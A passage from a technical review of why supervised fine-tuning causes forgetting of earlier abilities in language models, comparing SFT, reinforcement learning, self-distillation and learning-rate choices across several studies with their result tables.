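Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in more than the source of the answers. To isolate the effect of the source, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller experiment, ParityMNIST, with a network of about half a million weights. The network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so every even label is correct for a 4. They first trained it on this task and on recognising clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing.

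Many sets of labels are correct here. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another picked 0 or 4 at random for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. A third used an "oracle", which removes the wrong digits' probabilities from the original network's predictions and scales up the rest to sum to 1. Of all fully correct distributions, this is the closest to the original network in KL divergence.

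SFT on the oracle's labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, and SFT on the arbitrary labels caused more. SFT on labels from a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks. At least in this small network, a suitable choice of targets therefore removes most of the damage, and the cross-entropy loss is not harmful in itself.

We can also work out what the gradients looked like. During the first phase of training, the label for an even digit was equally likely to be any of the five even digits. Suppose the network has learned this fairly well and gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02:

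| Labels for an even digit | Probability of each label | Gradient length for one example | Length of the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Oracle (five even digits equally often) | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

At the start of training, every label is equally unlikely under all three schemes, so each example produces a logit gradient of the same length. The oracle's gradients nearly cancel because its labels vary in line with the network's predicted probabilities. The best and worst SFT versions therefore differed in whether their targets kept pushing the network in the same direction, but probably little in how unlikely individual targets were at first. A target with a probability of 0.18 is a mild case compared with one that contradicts a confident prediction.

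### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks, the results for all the methods fell on one curve. They measured the divergence on the new task, so predicting forgetting this way requires no data from the old one. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting for the image network (R² = 0.96) and 71% for the language models (R² = 0.71). The team attributes the difference to noise in the measurements.

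They tried other predictors on the image network too:

| Change between the original and fine-tuned network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original network first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned network first | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Weights, weighted by their importance for the old task | 0.58 |
| Internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

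They write that no other measure came close to predicting forgetting as well as KL divergence with the original model first, but the reverse order did nearly as well. By contrast, the total change in the weights predicts forgetting poorly, as Ye and colleagues' experiments also suggested.

It is less clear why divergence on one task should predict damage on another. Khan and colleagues' bound doesn't explain it, because it requires KL measured on the test's own prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism, but they found a clue in the image network, where training steps that changed the digit predictions more also tended to point more in the direction that increases the loss on clothing.

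Their theory is clearer about why reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small. Let S be the set of correct answers to a question and p(S) the total probability the original model p gives them. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p restricted to S) − log p(S)

The first term is zero when q is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed, so the smallest possible divergence is −log p(S). A model that is right a quarter of the time can become right every time at a cost of 1.39. By contrast, the earlier 100-token reference answer had a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, and a model that always wrote exactly that answer would be at a divergence of 31.8. (These figures put the new distribution first. In the other order the divergence would be infinite.)

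Sampling answers and keeping the correct ones produces exactly this nearest distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the nearest correct distribution the model can represent, under assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

### Which part of reinforcement learning protects other abilities

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to test whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model also learns from wrong answers. Two methods trained the model on its own answers and two on outside answers, and in each pair only one method also learned from wrong answers. The model forgot less when trained on its own answers, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

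Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on IFEval, on MMLU, or on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The drop is averaged over the tasks the model wasn't trained on, including competition mathematics and two safety tests. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the SFT answers, and the training used only the correct ones. GRPO, the main reinforcement learning method, compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question, while the older REINFORCE doesn't.

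| Model and method | IFEval: gain | IFEval: drop elsewhere | MMLU: gain | MMLU: drop elsewhere | Countdown: gain | Countdown: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
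| Qwen2.5 7B: REINFORCE | 5.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 11.9 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

REINFORCE often learned much less than GRPO, so its low forgetting isn't surprising. The Countdown results for GRPO are more convincing, because both models learned more than twice as much as with SFT and lost nothing elsewhere. GRPO included a KL penalty here, but removing it changed little, except when the Llama models trained on IFEval.

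At least part of the damage from SFT seems to be a change in how the models respond. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. A model that had only lost some knowledge would presumably still win occasionally. The Llama model may have been answering every request as if it were a number puzzle.

### The explanation with two modes

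Chen and colleagues explain their results through the order of the KL divergence. SFT minimises forward KL to the ideal answers. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β minimises reverse KL to the distribution

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the original model and r is the reward. They set β to 0.05, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The ideal distribution is thus almost exactly the original model's with the wrong answers removed, just like the oracle in the digit experiment.

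Reinforcement learning is usually expected to cause more forgetting because it minimizes reverse KL, which lets the model concentrate on one mode, or peak, of the target distribution and drop the others, whereas forward KL spreads probability over all of them.

Chen and colleagues simulated forward and reverse KL with bell curves on a line, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, forward KL preserved more old knowledge, as the usual view predicts. By the time the model's overlap with the new task had grown by 0.9, its overlap with the old knowledge had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had two bell curves, that overlap fell by 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL moved one curve to the new task and left the one on the old knowledge largely intact. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new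 task was further away.

The simulation makes the retention plausible, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the KL divergence's direction. The forward-KL runs used samples from the new task only, which is realistic for SFT. Some of the forgetting may therefore come from the lack of examples of the old mode.

### Why the model's own answers are not enough

Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on the original model's own correct answers, which they call Self-SFT. If the trouble with outside answers is their unlikely tokens, Self-SFT should have been nearly harmless. It wasn't. These are the drops on other tasks for the two smallest models, with the KL divergence from the original model on the new task:

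| New task and method | Llama 3.2 1B: drop | Llama 3.2 1B: KL | Qwen2.5 1.5B: drop | Qwen2.5 1.5B: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: own answers | 6.9 | 52.4 | 3.0 | 25.0 |
| IFEval: outside answers | 26.2 | 61.1 | 6.2 | 47.8 |
| IFEval: GRPO | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| MMLU: own answers | 34.6 | 39.3 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| MMLU: outside answers | 28.9 | 48.4 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| MMLU: GRPO | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
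| Countdown: own answers | 25.3 | 796.7 | 19.5 | 896.1 |
| Countdown: outside answers | 24.2 | 1254.7 | 29.5 | 846.6 |
| Countdown: GRPO | −0.6 | 70.6 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

The average drop was 21.2 points with outside answers, 17.2 with the model's own and 0.6 with GRPO. Switching to the model's own answers prevented less than a fifth of the forgetting, and the largest drop in the table came from training on the model's own answers. This is strong evidence against unlikely tokens being the main cause of forgetting in these runs. The learning rate, 10⁻⁴, was high. Lowering it to 10⁻⁵ reduced the forgetting, but the models then learned the new task less well.

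Across these 18 runs, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting, and they conclude that the relationship is only moderate. This somewhat understates the relationship, because KL is far larger on Countdown than on the other tasks and a single straight line fits badly. Within each task, the six runs give correlations of 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. But most of the strength of these correlations comes from the gap between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. When we compare SFT on the model's own answers with SFT on outside answers, the version with the higher KL forgot more in only two of six cases. KL is therefore useful for telling apart methods that forget a lot and methods that forget almost nothing, but much less useful for ranking the ones that forget a lot.

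Sampling new answers at the start of every epoch (pass through the data) did help. With this change, SFT of the two Qwen models reached at least about the same accuracy on IFEval and MMLU as SFT on outside answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on the answers GRPO had sampled during its run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO, which extends the result from the digit experiment to language models.

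In the first epoch, Self-SFT and the version with new samples train on the same kind of data. Unless their settings differed otherwise, Self-SFT's extra damage must come from training on the same answers again. By then the model has changed, so the old answers are no longer samples from its current distribution, and their gradients no longer cancel.

*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, describes an even simpler test. The company sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on them without filtering them. On average, the gradient at the start of such training is exactly zero, but the IFEval score fell at every learning rate large enough to be practical. Thinking Machines suggests that each finite batch differs a little from the model's true distribution, so the model drifts and its old samples become outside answers.

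Adam would make this drift worse. If a weight's gradient is pure noise, the denominator √v is about as large as a typical gradient, and averaging shrinks m to about 0.23 of that. Each step therefore still moves the weight by about 0.23 times the learning rate, however small the noise is. Over 1,000 steps, this random walk takes a weight about 32 learning rates from its starting point. A constant gradient would take it 1,000 learning rates away, so the drift is much slower than real learning, but it can happen without any surprising answers.

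### Distillation on the model's own answers

On-policy distillation scores each token the student writes by the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so training minimises reverse KL along the student's own answers. Lambert now counts the method among the main stages of post-training.

Thinking Machines used it to repair a model. They trained Qwen3-8B on company documents, some of them mixed with chat answers that the original model had written, and then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B on general chat prompts:

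| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled | 41% | 83% |

The repair used no documents, yet the model answered more questions about them afterwards. Much of what it had learned from them was evidently easier to restore than to teach, as was its ability to follow instructions. Chat answers from the model itself, Qwen3-8B, preserved its chat abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B.

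In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes an expert's answer to the question, while the student sees only the question. On a set of tool-use problems, the original model solved 42% and the teacher solved all of them. The teacher was also closer to the original model (KL divergence of 0.68) than a model fine-tuned on the expert answers was (1.26).

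They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks and tested it on the same six general tests as in *RL's Razor*:

| Method | Chemistry: new task | Chemistry: general | Tool use: new task | Tool use: general | Medicine: new task | Medicine: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.3 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| SFT, then distillation from the original | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
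| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 54.8 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 36.2 | 64.0 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

(The team reports 56.0 for SFT on tool use, but the six scores average 56.3.) Self-distillation produced the largest gains on every task and almost no forgetting. The team chose each model only by its score on the new task, without considering the retention scores. As in other experiments, IFEval accounts for much of the loss. After SFT on chemistry, the IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 35.3, more than half of the total loss, but MMLU also fell by 7 points and HumanEval by 11.

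Self-distillation can teach the model facts it has never seen, because the teacher's prompt contains them. After training on natural disasters from 2025, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. But self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT. It also did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, because a model that small learns too little from the example in its prompt, and it had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. Large changes in behaviour may therefore still need outside answers.

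The team derived the method from reverse KL but reports that forward KL worked best in practice. This suggests that sampling from the student matters more than the direction of the KL divergence, which is a problem for explanations based on direction.

Collecting the teacher's answers once and running SFT on them taught tool use better than SFT on the expert answers but worse than self-distillation. The team doesn't report how much the model forgot with this method. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports forgetting for a related method on programming problems, where SFT on the self-teacher's successful answers led to less learning and more forgetting than training on the student's own current answers. Theory doesn't yet help much here. According to *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), earlier analyses leave open how the hints in the teacher's prompt affect what the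 student learns.

### Gradient size or the end point of training

SFT on suitable answers can cause very little forgetting, so the choice of answers matters more than the cross-entropy loss. Outside answers with many unlikely tokens produce larger gradients, but those gradients don't necessarily cause the forgetting. These answers also lead to a final model that writes in a way the original rarely did, and a model that reached the same end point through many tiny updates might forget just as much.

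The evidence in *RL's Razor* suggests that forgetting depends on the model's final distribution. In the digit experiment, learning rates varied more than 300-fold, yet the final KL divergence predicted forgetting across all the runs. For the language models, SFT learning rates varied ninefold, and even the best SFT runs forgot more than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the path to the final distribution doesn't matter. The match they found between a network trained by reinforcement learning and its SFT student can't establish this, because the student's targets were close to the original network's distribution and probably also gave small average gradients.

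Dynamic Fine-Tuning trains on the same outside answers as SFT but shrinks the gradients of unlikely tokens. In the self-distillation experiments, it prevented about half of the forgetting on tool use and almost three quarters on medicine, and the model learned slightly more than with SFT. On chemistry, the model also forgot less than with SFT, but it learned much less. The tool use and medicine results are better evidence that unlikely tokens cause forgetting than Diao and colleagues' results, where the same method increased forgetting in two of three models.

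*Minifinetuning* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) came closer to changing only the end point. Its target for each token mixes the original model's prediction with the reference token. If the original model prefers another token, the mixture makes the reference token the most likely by a margin of 0.25. In the football example, the target probability is 0.60 for "truncated" and 0.35 for "ball". At the first step, the logit gradient is 0.6 times that of SFT, whereas Dynamic Fine-Tuning almost eliminates it. But Minifinetuning stops raising the probability of "truncated" at 0.60, while SFT keeps raising it towards 1.

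Belcak and colleagues measured the results by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters:

| Training text | Fall on the new subject: SFT | Fall on the new subject: Minifinetuning | Rise on general text: SFT | Rise on general text: Minifinetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9.3% | 8.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Law | 16.9% | 13.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
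| Mathematics | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Minifinetuning prevented between two thirds and four fifths of the damage while keeping most of the initial gradient on tokens where the model confidently predicts something else. This suggests that much of the harm comes from continuing to train on those tokens until the model is nearly certain of them. But models trained with this method learned 12% to 26% less, and it reduces the gradient at very uncertain positions to about a quarter. Even SFT did very little damage here, so the result may not carry over to runs where a model loses twenty points on a test.

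### Answers from stronger and older models

A model may find an outside answer unlikely because a better model wrote it or because a worse one did. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the first case in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on mathematics answers from either the stronger Qwen3-14B or a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had undergone reinforcement learning. The model learned mathematics about equally well from both sources, but it scored higher on average across twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning when trained on the copy's answers.

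The best mixture contained 70% of answers from the copy and 30% from the stronger model, so some less familiar answers helped. With one answer per problem, SFT still did worse on the other tests than reinforcement learning. It caught up when given as many answers as reinforcement learning had sampled, about 138,000, even though most of them were wrong. This fits the idea that many varied answers push a model less consistently in one direction than a single fixed answer does.

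Most of these scores were higher than the base model's, so they measure transfer more than forgetting, and some depend on format. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, no better than guessing. It scored 19.4% after SFT on the copy's answers but only 1.1% after SFT on Qwen3-14B's. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give an answer that could be scored.

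Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, looked at answers from older models. Developers often reuse such answers, and the team at Google DeepMind calls them stale. They wanted models to stop agreeing with a user who suggests a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. As the target, they used either the model's own response to the question without the suggestion, or a response by the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are the MMLU scores afterwards:

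| Model | Original | Own answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 61.0 | 61.6 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.9 | 66.0 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.4 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.3 | 89.1 | 66.4 |

Gemini lost 24 points on MMLU after training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and about one point after training on its own. The unlikely tokens may not explain the difference, because GPT-3.5 Turbo also makes more mistakes and Gemini may have learned to repeat them. Chen and colleagues and *RL's Razor* reduce this problem by removing answers with wrong results. MMLU is also a multiple-choice test like the training questions, so it is a poor test of unrelated abilities here.

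The effect nearly vanished when the older model was only one generation behind. Irpan and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests hidden in misleading prompts, using refusals from either the model itself or its predecessor. Training on the predecessor's refusals lowered MMLU by only 0.5 to 1.6 points compared with training on the model's own. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 87.5% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests after training on its predecessor's refusals, compared with 73.1% after training on its own. The team asks whether staleness is a matter of ability, style or something else. They compared the two sources only by the resulting scores, so measuring how probable the old answers were under each new model would be a good start.

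## Forgetting followed through training runs

We can't tell from a finished model's scores when it lost its abilities. The timing matters because successful training makes the target tokens likely, so any damage that unlikely tokens cause should come mostly before then.

Khan and colleagues argue that the problem instead develops during training. The reference answers stay fixed while the model changes, and the model may come to assign higher probability to other correct answers with different wording or intermediate steps. In their account, the reference answer then becomes unlikely, and cross-entropy produces large gradients that pull the model back towards it and disturb features that unrelated abilities rely on.

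Their main evidence is a run in which they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, a set of competition problems. They tracked the loss on the training answers and on held-out answers from the same dataset, along with accuracy on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test that the training didn't cover:

| Step | ARC-Challenge | MATH | Loss on training answers | Loss on held-out answers |
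|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9 | 48.1 | 1.85 | 1.88 |
| 500 | 59.1 | 52.5 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 52.3 | 56.5 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 2,000 | 49.5 | 61.2 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 45.2 | 62.4 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

### Most of the loss came early

Khan and colleagues point out that the held-out loss falls until step 1,000 and then starts to rise. They interpret the rise as the growing mismatch between the model and its references, and link it to the collapse on ARC-Challenge.

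But 14.6 points of the total 21.7-point drop in the ARC-Challenge score had already happened by step 1,000, while the held-out loss was still falling. The score fell by about 1.5 points per hundred steps up to then and by less than 0.2 afterwards. The held-out loss was also nearly the same at steps 500 and 5,000, although the ARC-Challenge scores were 14 points apart.

A more basic problem is that only the training answers produce gradients, not the held-out ones, and the training answers became steadily more likely. A loss of 0.04 per token corresponds to a typical target probability of about 0.96. The average error, 1 − p, can then be at most 0.04, and at most 0.6% of the training tokens can still have had a probability of 0.001 or less. At step 0, the average error was at least 0.19, unless some tokens had probabilities below one in 20,000. The large gradients in Khan and colleagues' explanation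 were therefore present at the start of the run and had mostly disappeared by the end.

The early drop fits large initial gradients much better than later drift, but this doesn't establish that those gradients caused the drop. Other things also change quickly at the start of training, such as the format of the model's answers. In addition, the size of Adam's steps depends little on the overall size of the gradients, so the steps don't necessarily shrink as the errors do.

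Between steps 2,000 and 5,000, the model still lost 4.3 points on ARC-Challenge while gaining 1.2 on MATH, even though it assigned high probability to nearly all its training targets by then. Small gradients that keep pushing in the same direction could cause this slow loss.

### How long was the run?

The 5,000 steps are hard to reconcile with the two passes through the data and 256 answers per batch that Khan and colleagues list. At that batch size, 5,000 steps use 1.28 million answers, or 640,000 per pass. The official MATH training set has 7,500 problems, so two passes with one answer per problem would take about 59 steps. The paper doesn't give the size of its training set, but reaching 5,000 steps with those problems would take about 85 answers per problem. Even if each "step" were only one of the eight partial batches that make up an update, a pass would have to contain 80,000 answers.

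If the run instead repeated 7,500 answers for 5,000 steps, the model trained on each one about 170 times. The rise in held-out loss would then come from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training answers and becomes overconfident on new ones.

The starting loss is also surprisingly high. Li and colleagues found that base models gave the tokens of worked mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.76 or more. For that average to be consistent with a loss of 1.85, nearly a quarter of the tokens would need probabilities of around 0.0005. The two figures come from different models and answers, so they need not agree, but the gap is large.

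### Training on answers from earlier checkpoints

As a remedy, Khan and colleagues replace most of the fixed reference answers with answers generated by the model at different stages of training. They first run ordinary SFT, save ten checkpoints at equal intervals, and use each checkpoint to generate an answer to every training prompt. They then start again from the original model and train with ordinary cross-entropy. The target is the reference answer a quarter of the time and a randomly chosen checkpoint's answer otherwise.

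They compared this method, trajectory-mixed supervision, with SFT on reference answers written by Llama-3.3-70B, SFT on the original model's own answers, SFT on answers from the finished SFT model, and the reinforcement learning method GRPO:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B: MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B: ARC | Qwen2.5-3B: MATH | Qwen2.5-3B: ARC | Llama-3.1-8B: MATH | Llama-3.1-8B: ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
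| None (original model) | 48.1 | 66.9 | 62.0 | 80.5 | 46.0 | 84.1 |
| SFT, reference answers | 62.4 | 42.3 | 80.3 | 42.7 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| SFT, original model's answers | 57.1 | 51.4 | 77.4 | 51.8 | 60.4 | 64.2 |
| SFT, finished model's answers | 61.9 | 48.3 | 79.6 | 45.2 | 63.1 | 60.8 |
| Trajectory-mixed | 62.8 | 65.4 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 64.9 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 63.5 | 66.7 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 65.4 | 83.8 |

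(The paper trains on six tasks but gives only one ARC-Challenge score per method. The 1.5B model's MATH score after SFT is exactly the one from step 5,000 of the earlier run, but its ARC-Challenge score is 2.9 points lower.)

Trajectory-mixed supervision caused almost as little forgetting as GRPO and gave slightly better results on MATH than ordinary SFT. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several texts, the 3B model's score fell from 53.6 to 24.1 with SFT and to 51.7 with trajectory-mixed supervision. In a smaller test on tool use and questions about images, scores on other tasks dropped by an average of 29.4 points with SFT and 2.6 with trajectory-mixed supervision.

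After SFT on the original model's own answers, ARC-Challenge scores still fell by 15.5 to 28.7 points for the three models, 20.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 9.7 points for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. Across all five models, switching from outside answers to the model's own prevented only a quarter to two fifths of the loss. Unlikely targets therefore can't be the whole cause here, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' results.

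The mixture's success is also hard to explain by probability. A quarter of its targets are the outside answers that do so much damage in ordinary SFT, and most of the rest come from models already trained to imitate them. In a further test on Qwen2.5-3B, Khan and colleagues drew the checkpoint answers only from the first or last third of training. Late answers should be less likely under the original model than early ones, because the later checkpoints had moved further from it. Yet the average drop on other tasks was 2.0 points with late answers and 4.5 with early ones.

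Khan and colleagues attribute the mixture's smaller drop to the variety of its answers and their closeness to what the model would write. But training on the finished model's answers alone produced a drop of 35.1 points. Over two passes, the model sees the same answer twice with that method, and usually two different answers with the mixture. It would be surprising if that difference alone reduced the drop from 35 points to 2. The explanation would be more plausible if the runs were actually much longer.

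After SFT on one of the six tasks, the 3B model lost an average of 39.2 points on the other five, from an average starting score of 56.9. Four of the six tasks test mathematics or arithmetic, and one of those is a subset of another, so training on one of the four should help with the other three. Such a large loss suggests that the models often stopped answering in a form the tests could score.

Khan and colleagues also blame a second process, in which SFT on a single reference makes the model abandon other valid solutions. On MATH, the entropy of the 1.5B model's final answers fell from 2.45 to 0.85 with SFT, but only to 1.28 with mixed answers. But a model that solves more problems will naturally give less varied answers, and SFT didn't reduce the number of problems the model could solve. The share it solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 62% to 66% with SFT and to 74% with mixed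 answers.

### The same answers at a lower learning rate

Lowering the learning rate doesn't change the training answers or their initial probabilities. If it removes most of the forgetting, then unlikely answers alone aren't enough to cause severe forgetting.

*SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* tests this on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 patient notes with questions that require a medical calculation. The team trained for up to 20 passes and kept the checkpoint with the best medical score, without looking at retention. The general score averages IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, except for Gemma, where it leaves out HumanEval:

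| Learning rate and loss | Qwen2.5-3B: medical | Qwen2.5-3B: general | Qwen3-4B: medical | Qwen3-4B: general | Gemma3-4B: medical | Gemma3-4B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶, SFT | 54.6 | 33.4 | 57.8 | 54.3 | 55.1 | 26.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶, token weights | 50.7 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 61.4 | 53.5 | 34.3 |
| 10⁻⁶, SFT | 49.5 | 62.0 | 54.8 | 78.4 | 55.9 | 67.3 |
| 10⁻⁶, token weights | 48.1 | 64.8 | 48.9 | 78.8 | 53.4 | 71.5 |

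Reducing the learning rate to a fifth raised the general score by 31 points on average and lowered the medical score by 2.4. The token weights, which reduce the influence of unlikely tokens, raised the general score by 12 points at the higher learning rate and lowered the medical score by 1.7. At the lower rate, they raised the general score by only 2.5 points and lowered the medical score by 3.3.

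The token weights reduced forgetting at the higher learning rate, which is evidence that unlikely tokens contribute to it. But lowering the learning rate for all tokens helped more than twice as much, and left little for the weights to improve. Wu, Tam and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they masked unlikely tokens while training Llama 3 8B.

The method is called token-adaptive loss reweighting, and its weight for a target with probability p is

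w = p^(1/τ), but never less than 0.01

For each batch, the training code sets τ to the median of the answers' average losses. With τ = 1, the weight is p, as in Dynamic Fine-Tuning. With τ = 0.5, it is p², so a token with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with probability 0.05 gets the minimum weight of 0.01.

The team reports that fixing τ at 1 limited Qwen3-4B to 21.7% on the medical task, and attributes this to weights on unlikely tokens being too small. But once the typical loss falls below 1, the adaptive τ would make those weights even smaller if there were no minimum weight. The model may therefore learn unlikely tokens because of the minimum rather than the adaptive τ.

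Unlikely targets also disappeared early in these runs. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of target tokens with a probability below 0.05 dropped sharply during the first pass (about 630 of 12,600 steps), was close to zero by the second and stayed there. As in Khan and colleagues' run, the training answers became more likely, which is the opposite of what their explanation requires. Any forgetting after the second pass must have come mainly from gradients on fairly likely tokens, or from movement that began earlier.

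### Why smaller steps might help

If forgetting depended only on the total change needed to learn the task, many small steps should do as much harm as a few large ones. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* offers a theoretical reason why they might do less. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, the increase in loss on earlier text is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ is the size of each step in the model's output distribution and k₁ and k₂ are constants. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first.

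The same theory predicts that the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the expected number of unlikely tokens in an answer. Quadrupling that number would thus halve the largest safe step. This would explain why models trained to classify shopping results tolerated a higher learning rate when the training answers contained only a label and no reasoning.

This is weak evidence about unlikely tokens, because the proof assumes that they require much larger changes than the rest. The proof also gives only upper limits on the damage, which may be much lower in practice. Besides differing in the number of unlikely tokens, label-only answers are shorter than answers with reasoning and don't teach a new way of writing.

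### Tuning for retention as well as learning

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B for two passes over the tool-use data from the self-distillation experiments, varying both the learning rate and the batch size. Models trained with two of the settings learned the task almost equally well but differed greatly in how much they forgot. The model trained with the gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on the general tests.

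They also repeated the worst case of forgetting in Chen and colleagues' comparison, in which Llama 3.1 8B lost 38.5 points on other tasks after SFT on MMLU questions. With a different learning rate and batch size, the model learned MMLU as well from SFT on outside answers as from GRPO, with essentially no forgetting. The large gap between SFT and reinforcement learning in that comparison therefore depended heavily on the settings, which weakens the case that training on outside answers unavoidably causes forgetting.

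Joshi and colleagues found that self-distillation still had an advantage on some tasks. They chose the settings for each method by adding the gain on the new task to the change on the general tests, using separate data for selection where they had enough:

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: general loss | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
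| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

On the bar exam task, SFT gained only 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5 when general performance could fall by at most three points. Careful tuning can thus remove most of the forgetting on one task but leave a conflict between learning the task and keeping general performance on another. Joshi and colleagues didn't measure the probability of the reference answers, so we don't know whether the legal answers were less likely under the model than the chemistry ones.

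In their runs, severe forgetting began early, so stopping sooner wouldn't have prevented it. They looked for a warning sign in the training loss and in several measures of how far the weights had moved, but none of these distinguished runs with forgetting from runs without it. They didn't track gradient sizes or held-out loss, measurements that would have tested Khan and colleagues' explanation more directly.

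Most of the decline came from tests where the model writes an answer, including code, mathematics and instruction following. Scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU fell much less. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports the same difference for a group of tests that includes ARC-Challenge, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Khan and colleagues used the same rate for Qwen2.5-7B and report a drop of 35.3 points on ARC-Challenge alone. The training data differed, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that format or scoring accounts for part of their large losses.

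Lowering the learning rate doesn't always let a model learn a task without forgetting. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025), a model learning to label parts of speech lost its general abilities within a few steps at a rate of 10⁻³. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, it learned the task poorly and still forgot a lot. At 10⁻⁴, it avoided severe forgetting but failed to learn the task. Even that rate is a hundred times the one that preserved most general abilities on MedCalc, so a lower rate over a much longer run might have succeeded.

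### When a lower learning rate did more damage

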